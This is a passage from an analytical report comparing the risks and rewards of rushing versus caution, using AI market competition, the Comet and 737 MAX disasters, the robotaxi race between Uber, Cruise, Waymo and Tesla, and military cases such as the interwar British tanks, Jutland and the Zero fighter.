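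Taboga doubts that distillation can copy everything. An imitator learns what the original model does when things go well, but not how it recovers from mistakes. If the copy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a task of 100 steps. Leading companies can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to train on.

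The scarcity of computing power does protect large companies. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of its July release because it could not serve them all. But this protection comes from having chips and money, and an early entrant may have neither. Network effects are weak for a chatbot, since one person's answers do not improve much when a neighbour uses the same service. A large user base does give a company conversations and corrections to learn from, which rivals cannot easily buy.

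The evidence is mixed on how hard it is for users to switch services. The 170 users of AI chat services surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used 2.83 of them on average, and only 17.6% used just one. ChatGPT, which reached the market before Claude and Google's chatbot, was the service people most often switched from. But one participant interviewed in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Google's Gemini for his hobbies because he didn't want to teach another model about his interests.

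Businesses seem more loyal, yet their leading supplier has changed. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their AI provider in a year. But OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Shares can shift this much with little switching because companies tend to add a supplier rather than drop one, and in a fast-growing market new spending soon exceeds old. The figures probably come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact shares.

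Software developers can switch easily between AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of them through one connection. Taboga estimates that the proprietary models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. They lost share even though their traffic almost tripled in those six months. Most corporate customers could not switch so quickly, because their tools and security rules depend on a particular supplier.

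Some users keep using the same model even on OpenRouter. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that new models gained most of their initial users within weeks and that popular apps used several models at once. But demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed high even though a Google model was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. *State of AI* (2026), a much larger study of OpenRouter traffic, found that the first model to solve a particular task tends to keep the users who adopted it for that task.

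When customers can switch easily, arriving late harms a careful developer less in the long run, because customers will still come for a better product. But each month it spends behind its rivals does more damage, because customers can also leave within weeks.

The entry studies are least informative about self-reinforcing leads. The closest precedent in Lieberman and Montgomery's review is Samsung. After becoming the leader in memory chips, it entered each new generation before its rivals and used the high early profits to pay for the next. But makers of chip-printing machines failed when they entered a new generation before the materials their machines depended on were ready.

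RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) considers whether an early lead in AGI would fade, as most commercial leads do, or become lasting economic dominance. It leaves both outcomes open, because AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader make its advantage permanent. One possible difference is recursive self-improvement, which played no part in Samsung's lead.

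## What happened when rushed aircraft and robotaxis met more careful rivals?

Unlike statistics on market entry, accident inquiries show how careful a firm was, because investigators reconstruct what engineers knew, tested and left out. Such inquiries cover at least one side in each of three contests in passenger transport: the de Havilland Comet against the Boeing 707, the Boeing 737 MAX against the Airbus A320neo, and the race to run robotaxis (self-driving taxis). We cannot estimate from famous crashes how often haste ends in disaster, but they help us work out what it would have taken to add a missing precaution, and why one firm ended up ahead.

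### The Comet and the Boeing 707

De Havilland, a British manufacturer, began designing the Comet in September 1946 and first flew it in July 1949. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than usual.

Three Comets broke up in the air in less than a year, near Calcutta in May 1953, off Elba in January 1954 and off Naples in April 1954, killing 99 people in all. An Indian court blamed a thunderstorm for the first crash. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) blamed metal fatigue for the second. Each flight had stretched the cabin a little, and cracks grew from the corner of a window in the roof until the cabin burst. Little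 of the Naples aircraft could be recovered, but the same explanation seemed to fit.

De Havilland had tested the cabin well beyond the rules. Regulators required a test at one and a third times the working pressure, and de Havilland went to twice. In 1953, when engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, it also pressurised a test section of the cabin over and over until it cracked. The section lasted far longer than the 10,000 flights planned for each aircraft, and far longer than any Comet in service did:

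| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 |
| Comet that investigators tested in a water tank | about 3,060 |
| Comet lost off Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost off Naples | 900 |

*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an accident history by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the difference. De Havilland ran the fatigue test on the same section it had already tested at twice the working pressure. That overload had made the metal at the squarish window corners, where stress was highest, more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet an airline flew. The high-pressure test was an extra precaution, but it spoiled the fatigue test. In 1956 British regulators began to require a fresh cabin for fatigue tests.

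De Havilland's original design was not reckless by the definition used here. The court found that the company had followed good engineering practice at the time and could not be blamed for thinking the high-pressure test ruled out fatigue. The 1953 test is a little harder to defend. A month earlier, regulators had circulated a proposal for 15,000 cycles at more than the working pressure, to allow for differences between cabins of the same design. De Havilland used roughly the working pressure, but the overstretched section might have passed the harder test too.

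The decision to resume flights after Elba looks worse. De Havilland modified every part it suspected, but it did not suspect fatigue in the cabin. Comets went back into service on 23 March 1954, while the search for wreckage continued, and the Naples crash killed 21 people 16 days later. According to the FAA, the aviation minister had already acknowledged that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might share an undiscovered cause. The obvious precaution was to wait for the wreckage, most of which salvage crews had raised by the end of August. Waiting would have cost the airline several months of revenue but hardly affected the race. No other jet airliner was in service, and the prototype of the 707 did not fly until that July.

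Boeing clearly won, building more than 850 of its 707s to de Havilland's 114 Comets of all versions. Because of the crashes, the Comet was out of airline service for four years and lost most of its orders. By the time the redesigned Comet 4 began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, its lead over the 707 had shrunk from six years to three weeks. But the 707 also suited most airlines better, since it carried roughly twice as many passengers. Boeing had more money, too, because the US Air Force was buying a tanker aircraft developed from the same prototype. Without the crashes, the Comet would probably have sold much better in the mid-1950s but still lost the long-haul market to larger American jets.

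Boeing was careful about fatigue. It gave the 707 extra structure to carry the load if one part failed, and features to stop a crack from spreading, which made the aircraft somewhat heavier and more complex. It also had the Comet's example to learn from. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers admitting in private that the same thing would have happened to them if they had gone first. The Comet is therefore better evidence that going second helps than that caution does.

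### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

Boeing, the reckless firm in the contest between the 737 MAX and the A320neo, was the follower. Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing was still considering an entirely new aircraft in July 2011, when American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Boeing promised American a 737 with new engines instead of an entirely new aircraft, and its board approved the 737 MAX on 30 August.

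The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. The engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail's stabiliser to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

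In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to force down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators also found a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance at Lion Air, but neither should have been enough to destroy an aircraft.

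People at Boeing had seen the danger. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 one of its engineers asked whether the failure of a single sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable. Boeing persuaded regulators to let it omit MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing skipped protective steps of known value, so it was reckless in a way that de Havilland's designers were not.

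The precautions would have been cheap. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, and after the crashes Boeing changed the software to compare the two readings and to act only once. Training was a bigger commercial problem, because airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. Other customers would have wanted concessions too, but Boeing estimated the direct cost of the grounding at about $20 billion, more than a hundred times the Southwest discount.

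Regulators could have prevented the second crash. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, and kept them grounded for 20 months.

Deliveries show what happened to Boeing's position in the market:

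| Year | Boeing 737s, all versions | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 | 626 |
| 2019 | 127 | 642 |
| 2020 | 43 | 446 |
| 2024 | 265 | 602 |
| 2025 | 447 | 607 |

MCAS was only one cause of the fall. The pandemic cut demand in 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because four bolts were missing. The FAA then capped production, and a strike later stopped it for weeks. Boeing lost more than $35 billion between 2019 and 2024, some of it on military and long-haul aircraft. In October 2025 the A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered airliner in history.

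Airbus was already ahead before the crashes. By the end of 2018 it had taken about 6,500 orders for the A320neo family, compared with about 5,000 for the MAX. It had launched earlier, and Boeing had no strong competitor to the A321neo, the largest version. The crashes turned a moderate lead into a large one. Boeing survived largely because Airbus had sold its production for years ahead, which left airlines with no other supplier. In a market with more suppliers, Boeing might not have survived. By 2025 it was again taking more net orders than Airbus.

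It's less clear that Airbus won by being careful. The A320 stands higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted under its wings more easily, and Airbus did not face the same temptation. Launching the MAX quickly was not a mistake in itself, because an all-new aircraft would have arrived years later and Airbus would have taken many of Boeing's customers in the meantime. But Boeing could have hurried without relying on one sensor or concealing MCAS from the pilots.

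### Uber and Cruise

Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over was watching a television show on a phone.

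Uber had removed two safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, that braking system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Keeping the second person would have meant paying another salary, but it would not have slowed development. After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and it sold the self-driving unit in December 2020. The crash damaged the project, but Uber was also losing a lot of money and had fewer riders because of the pandemic, so it might well have sold the unit anyway.

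Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), got much further. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo, Google's sister company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. But its software had misread the collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

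Cruise's next decisions harmed it more than the crash did. Its staff knew about the dragging by the following morning, but the company left it out of its first public account. In meetings with regulators, employees tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not point out the dragging at the end. Telling regulators everything at once would not have delayed the technology. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. It later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

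GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on it since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Those reasons are plausible, since Cruise had never come close to making a profit. But because of the suspension, Cruise had also lost its chief executive, about a quarter of its staff and most of a year on the road, while Waymo grew to more than 150,000 paid rides a week. GM probably left when it did because of the safety failure and its concealment, and without them it might not have left at all.

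Nobody outside Cruise can tell whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's, because only Waymo had disclosed how many driverless miles its cars covered. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, counted crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would typically have reported to the police. There were 50 involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's.

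### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. It took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari). By late 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

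Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in the 270 million driverless miles they had covered by June 2026. The IIHS study, which covers an earlier 50 million miles, found an 81% reduction. It also found that Waymo's rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. That rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, but it cleaned and classified the crash reports itself.

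These figures are weak evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may not show how safe the current fleet is.

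Freeways have been Waymo's weak point. The company drove on them for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it suspended those trips in May 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones, and that in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such cases. It had already recalled its software in December 2025, after cars drove past stopped school buses. Freeway trips returned gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

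Like the Comet's operator in March 1954, Waymo applied a fix and resumed service, and the fault came back. Waymo says that this time nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. It then suspended freeway trips in the other states as well, where California had no power to order it. The suspension affects five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and city rides continue. Waymo has been cautious on the whole, but resuming freeway service in July looks premature in retrospect.

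Caution is only one reason for Waymo's lead. Waymo also started years before most of its rivals, and Google's parent company could afford to fund it for more than a decade with almost no revenue. A start-up that moved as slowly would probably have run out of money. But Uber and GM were large companies too, and GM's $10 billion did not save Cruise after it lost its permits.

### Tesla as the live test

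Tesla, the electric carmaker, is trying to overtake Waymo with a cheaper system that uses cameras without Waymo's laser sensors. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. The service began in Austin in June 2025, with ten to twelve cars and a Tesla employee in each. More than a year later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, described progress towards fully driverless operation as slow. Tesla kept the costly safeguard of an employee in the car for longer than its publicity suggested it would, and the two companies differ less in practice than Musk's forecasts imply.

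Tesla's robotaxi service is now growing quickly. Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, based on a public tracking site, and reports Tesla's announcement on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla did not say whether that total includes miles with an employee on board. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had announced just over one million unsupervised miles three months earlier. If the December total is entirely unsupervised, the distance grew almost tenfold in three months. Waymo took a decade to cover its first 10 million miles, but it had to develop much of the technology along the way.

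Tesla's safety record is still too short to judge. In July the company said that its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Smart Cities Dive reports that human drivers in Waymo's four cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles in the insurance institute's study, compared with 1.28 for Waymo. At the human rate, 380,000 miles would produce about 1.5 crashes, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of having none.

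Later reports are less flattering. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was involved in eight crashes in the two months after its Austin launch, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a Tesla critic who writes as Motorhead (2026) uses federal reports to argue that the robotaxis' crashes are increasing faster than their mileage. But that calculation needs a reliable count of driverless miles, which Tesla's announcements do not include.

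In December 2026 Waymo leads in paid rides and in the number of cities it serves, so the faster approach has not yet won. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in California, so it can expand with fewer of the checks that stopped Cruise and took Waymo off the freeways. If Tesla reaches Waymo's size with a similar crash rate, Waymo's extra years of testing will have made it little safer than a follower that tested less. A serious Tesla crash would test whether the company deals with regulators better than Cruise did.

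## Did armed forces that took more risks with new weapons fight better?

Armed forces rarely get years of daily use to expose a weapon's faults, as happened with the Comet and the 737 MAX. They buy weapons in peacetime, try them out in exercises and often learn only in battle whether the exercises were a useful test.

### When a new way of fighting weakens an army

In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (a 2021 conference paper, developed into an article for *International Security* in 2022), Kendrick Kuo argues that innovation can leave an armed force weaker than before. A force usually cuts an old capability to build a new one, and it ends up stronger only if it gains more than it gives up. Nobody knows the right balance in advance. The danger is greatest when a force's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers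 who can't do their job with the means they have are tempted to bet on one invention that is supposed to do everything. They read too much into thin evidence and scrap tried methods before the new one is proven. A force that faces only one of the two pressures has more time to test and less reason to gamble.

Kuo's main example is the British army between the world wars. The empire had grown from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, while the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in about two years. To solve this problem, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, two officers who became famous military writers, proposed fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks. These would break into the enemy's rear while infantry and artillery followed to occupy the ground. Fuller reckoned that one such division would be worth at least four existing divisions.

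The army tried the idea three times, and it failed each time. In 1927 an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and reached the objective before the experimental force. In 1928 the same division, with some tanks and extra artillery, fought the armoured force to a stalemate. In 1934 a larger mobile force had three days to raid behind the lines of an unmechanised infantry division. The defenders sent motorised units behind the raiders and blocked their retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the force's commander rather than the idea.

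The tank enthusiasts had some excuse. The general who directed the 1928 exercises admitted that he had designed them to show the armoured force's limitations, and the army could not afford enough suitable tanks for a fair trial. But the army did not need exercises to see the main objection. German guns and mines had destroyed British tanks in the First World War, and even a small high-velocity gun could destroy a British tank of the 1920s. Cutting the supporting troops despite this was reckless under the definition used here. By 1939 the army's armoured division had only one infantry battalion, against the four that later became standard.

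The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having tanks, so the German army started later. It considered two radical schemes of its own, a small professional strike force and a guerrilla war against invaders, but dropped both as unworkable. It then added tanks to the methods it had used in 1918, with infantry, artillery and engineers moving alongside them. It relied mainly on anti-tank guns to stop enemy tanks, and trained its own tank crews to retreat and draw the enemy toward those guns.

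The two armies fought in the deserts of Libya and Egypt from February 1941. The British began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery, on the open ground their tank theorists had hoped for, but did badly for 16 months. Their tanks charged without artillery fire to suppress the German guns, which destroyed them. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded that winter, but the British lost many tanks, and the Germans captured the port the following June.

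British results improved once commanders brought back the older methods. In July 1942 infantry and artillery, with a few heavy tanks, slowed, then stopped the German advance at El Alamein. Before attacking there in October, General Bernard Montgomery spent almost two months rehearsing infantry, gunners and tank crews together. His opening bombardment destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. He had told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties, and the army suffered 13,110.

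By October, however, the British also had new American Sherman tanks and about twice as many men and tanks as their opponents, who were short of fuel. Many of the earlier British tanks had carried a gun without an effective explosive shell, so a crew could do little about an anti-tank gun even after spotting it. Kuo can reply that the British had also outnumbered the Germans when they lost, and that British defence improved in July, before Montgomery or the Shermans arrived. But by then the German commander, Erwin Rommel, was at the end of a very long supply line. The all-tank doctrine probably caused several British defeats and prolonged the campaign, but Britain and its allies won both the campaign and the war.

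The German side of the comparison is weaker evidence for caution. Hitler's government gave its army far more money from 1933, so the careful army also had growing resources, which the reckless one lacked. Kuo does not treat the German case as a test of his theory, because he makes no prediction about how well innovation works under milder pressure.

He also criticises how his field chooses its cases. A 2006 review found that researchers had in effect defined a military innovation as a change that made a force more effective, and that few would think of studying a harmful one. Stephen Rosen, whose book *Winning the Next War* shaped the field, searched for clear cases of bad innovation in the US military and found none. Defining innovation this way creates survivorship bias, because it excludes changes that failed.

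Kuo's own sample leans the other way, because he looked for innovations that failed. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, also compares the US Navy with the Air Force before the Korean War, and two redesigns of US Army divisions in the 1950s and 1960s.

*On Optimism about New Military Technologies* argues that rivalry between the services and competition for money among programme managers have led the US military to expect too much too soon from new technology. It recommends independent reviews and paying for new weapons in stages. Andrews and Macdonald (2016), in *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, add that a force can come to depend on its new equipment. Drones, for instance, keep pilots out of danger but rely on satellites that an enemy can attack.

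### Who gains by adopting early

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, makes a more favourable case for early adopters in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the first mover's advantage depends on how much a major innovation costs and how far a force must change its training, careers and habits to use it. Rivals quickly copy an innovation that is cheap and requires little change, so the advantage is brief. When an innovation is expensive and requires extensive change, few can follow, and a force that manages both may stay ahead for decades. His clearest example is the aircraft carrier, which many navies saw the value of but very few managed to operate in fleets.

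HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, also shows what a rich country can gain by moving first, without being reckless. Its heavy guns were all of one calibre, and it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. According to *A Brief History of the Battle of Skagerrak* (Krámli and Kiss, 2026), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had planned the German fleet on the assumption that battleships would stay about the same size and price. Germany now had to build much bigger ships and widen the Kiel Canal to let them through. By the end of 1914, Britain had 34 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 22.

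Horowitz and Kuo disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz finds that early adoption helps forces that can afford an innovation and reorganise around it, while Kuo describes an army that adopted one because it could afford nothing else. Horowitz also treats invention as only the start. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan did more with it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* makes the same point about AI, warning against assuming that a technical breakthrough means a government has adopted it.

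In the subtitle of *The Origins of Victory* (2023), Andrew Krepinevich claims that disruptive innovation "determines the fates of great powers". Reviewing the book in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, Overy (2024) describes military history as a long game of catch-up, which suggests that the advantages gained from innovation tend to be temporary.

None of this work separates forces that skipped precautions from forces that were merely early. For that we have to look at single weapons.

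### Jutland: rate of fire against safe ammunition

The British building programme that began with the Dreadnought also produced the battlecruiser, which had a battleship's guns but thinner armour and more speed. On 31 May 1916, six British battlecruisers under Vice Admiral David Beatty met five German ones off Jutland, Denmark. Two of Beatty's ships, Indefatigable and Queen Mary, blew up within the first hour or so, and a third British battlecruiser, Invincible, blew up that evening. According to Jutland 1916's *Battleship Design and Anti Flash*, 3,309 men died on the three ships, more than half of the 6,094 British sailors killed in the battle.

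A heavy gun needed a steady supply of cordite, the explosive that fired its shells. Crews took it from a magazine deep in the ship, passed it through a handling room and hoisted it up an armoured shaft to the turret. Doors along this route were supposed to keep a fire in the turret from reaching the magazine, but they also slowed the guns. After an indecisive battle at Dogger Bank in January 1915, Beatty decided that his ships had fired too slowly to destroy the Germans. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes how crews then packed extra cordite into the spaces meant to stop a fire, and how many left the doors open.

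The German navy had drawn a different lesson from the same battle. A British shell had set fire to charges below one of the rear turrets of the battlecruiser Seydlitz, and the fire spread to the turret next to it. Accounts of the deaths range from 120 to 190. Weapons and Warfare's *Conclusions after the Dogger Bank Battle* quotes one of the ship's officers telling a colleague that if so many men died "in accordance with regulations, then they are somehow wrong". The navy limited the number of charges outside the magazines, redesigned the doors and changed its training. At Jutland a shell hit the working chamber of one of the same two turrets. It disabled the turret but did not cause a disaster like the one at Dogger Bank, according to History of War's *SMS Seydlitz*.

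Historians still argue about why the British ships exploded. In *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?* (1998), Nicholas Lambert notes that nearly all agree the armour was inadequate. The Queen Mary carried 3,900 tons of it, about 14% of the ship's weight, compared with 21% for the Seydlitz. Thin armour explains how a shell could get in, but not why the whole ship then blew up. According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Lambert blamed the stacking of cordite in the turrets to fire faster. The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916* gives much the same explanation, describing exposed charges that formed "a direct train of Cordite" from the turret to the magazine.

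Other historians put more weight on the cordite itself. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, explains that British cordite became less stable with age and could form dangerous dust. Several British warships blew up in harbour during the war, when their crews were not rushing to fire. German propellant was much less likely to explode. When bombs hit the battleship Gneisenau in 1942, more than 23 tons of a later version burned in a magazine, lifting a 750-ton turret at least 50 centimetres, but did not explode. On this view, the German ships survived turret fires at Jutland mainly because of the chemistry of their propellant.

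The best evidence that handling mattered too comes from the battlecruiser Lion, Beatty's flagship. It used British cordite, but its chief gunner had limited the charges outside the magazine despite considerable opposition. A shell wrecked one of its turrets and killed almost everyone inside, but the ship survived. One ship isn't conclusive, especially since the crew also closed the magazine doors in time and the blast escaped through the turret roof. The two explanations are compatible, though, because exposed charges let a fire reach the magazine and unstable cordite made the magazine more likely to explode.

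Leaving the doors open was the more reckless of the two failures, because everyone knew they were there for protection. The navy had tested its cordite, but according to Naval Gazing (2020), no test involved a realistic quantity in a confined space. The results therefore gave false reassurance, like de Havilland's fatigue test on a cabin that it had already overstretched. After another battleship, the Vanguard, exploded at anchor in July 1917, the navy hurried to supply its ships with safer cordite, which the main fleet had by March 1918.

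Beatty's ships gained little from fast shooting in the opening phase. Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of Jutland* (2016) counts 6 British hits to at least 22 German ones. Poor positioning, smoke and inaccurate ranges explain a good part of the difference. But the Invincible, one of the fastest-firing ships in the British navy, did better later in the day. Shortly before it blew up, it helped inflict the damage that led the Germans to scuttle the battlecruiser Lützow that night.

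Britain therefore lost ships and thousands of lives in the battle through careless handling, but these losses did not change the naval campaign. Britain had so many more ships than Germany that it kept control of the North Sea and continued its blockade. A navy closer to Germany's in size might have lost that control by making the same mistake.

### The Zero fighter and the American alternative

Japan's navy chose performance over protection more deliberately. In 1937 it asked for a carrier fighter that was fast, could stay in the air for many hours and could out-turn its rivals. The engines available produced less than 1,000 horsepower, so Jiro Horikoshi, Mitsubishi's chief designer, met the demand by saving weight wherever he could. His fighter, the Zero, entered service in 1940 without pilot armour or self-sealing fuel tanks, which have a rubber layer that swells to close bullet holes.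 It weighed about 3,700 pounds empty. The Grumman Wildcat, the US Navy's main fighter in 1942, had both kinds of protection and weighed some 2,000 pounds more.

At first, giving up protection to gain range worked, and it helped Japan win the Philippines campaign. On 8 December 1941 Zeros flew roughly 500 miles from Taiwan to escort bombers attacking American airfields in the Philippines. Few other fighters of the time could have flown that far, fought and returned. Because the Zeros could, Japan did not need to use its main carriers there.

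The Japanese Zero climbed better, turned more tightly and flew further than the American Wildcat. But a short burst of fire could set a Zero alight, while a Wildcat could often fly home with dozens of holes in it. American pilots learned to avoid slow turning fights, to dive away from trouble and to fly in pairs that protected each other. John Lundstrom, who reconstructed the carrier battles of early 1942 from both sides' records in *The First Team*, found that Wildcats and Zeros shot each other down in roughly equal numbers. The Wildcat's protection and its pilots' tactics must therefore have made up for much of the Zero's advantage in performance.

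From 1943 the Americans no longer had to choose between speed and protection. The new Grumman Hellcat had an engine of about 2,000 horsepower, enough to carry armour and self-sealing fuel tanks and still outrun the Zero. Japan could not reliably build a comparable engine in large numbers. How much speed a designer has to give up for safety thus depends partly on the rest of the technology, and a country with better engines can build planes that are both faster and safer.

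Japan's pilots were harder to replace than its aircraft. It had trained a small, highly skilled group of naval pilots before the war and lost many of them over the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943. Armour would have saved some. Others died because their base at Rabaul was more than 500 miles from the fighting at Guadalcanal, and a pilot in a damaged plane often could not get back. The long range that Horikoshi had achieved by leaving out protection made such missions possible. In June 1944, Japan sent hastily trained replacements against Hellcats in the Battle of the Philippine Sea and lost about ten aircraft for every American one on the first day.

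In 1937 few carrier fighters anywhere had this kind of protection, and even the first Wildcats lacked it, so the Zero's original design was not clearly reckless. But unprotected Japanese bombers were already catching fire over China that year, and by 1940 the air war in Europe had convinced other countries that protection was needed. The US Navy began refitting its fighters in 1941. Japan added only limited protection to the Zero, most of it in 1944, by which time leaving it out had become much harder to defend.

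### Keeping a damaged carrier afloat

The American and Japanese navies each lost a carrier to explosions of aviation fuel vapour. At the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, Japanese torpedoes damaged fuel tanks on the USS Lexington. The crew had put out the fires and was landing aircraft again when vapour exploded below deck, and the ship had to be abandoned. Two years later, in the Philippine Sea, an American submarine hit Japan's newest carrier, the Taiho, with a single torpedo. The Taiho had an armoured flight deck and could still sail at high speed, but fuel was leaking. An inexperienced officer ordered the crew to open the ventilation system to clear the fumes, which spread them through the ship. The Taiho blew up about six hours after the torpedo hit.

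The Americans learned quickly from the Lexington. Less than a month later, at the Battle of Midway, the crew of the USS Yorktown drained the fuel lines before the Japanese attacked and filled them with carbon dioxide, which cannot burn. Three bombs hit the ship around noon. Within about two hours the crew had patched the flight deck and relit the boilers, and the next Japanese attackers mistook the Yorktown for an undamaged carrier and hit it with two torpedoes. The ship was still afloat two days later, when a submarine torpedoed it again, and it sank the following morning.

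The Yorktown had also reached Midway because of hasty repairs. A bomb had damaged it in the Coral Sea, and early estimates put the repairs at up to three months. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wanted the ship back in three days. The dockyard made the most important repairs and left some of the boilers damaged. Nimitz knew the work was incomplete but had good reason to accept the risk, because code-breakers had told him that a major attack was coming. His gamble gave the Americans a third carrier at Midway. The Yorktown's aircraft sank one Japanese carrier and helped to sink another, and the ship drew attacks that might otherwise have hit the other two American carriers.

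Damage control affected the Battle of Midway, but Japan lost four carriers there mainly because American dive bombers caught them by surprise while their hangars held fuelled and armed aircraft. Even superb crews might not have saved them. American crews did not always save their ships either, and the US Navy lost two more carriers that autumn.

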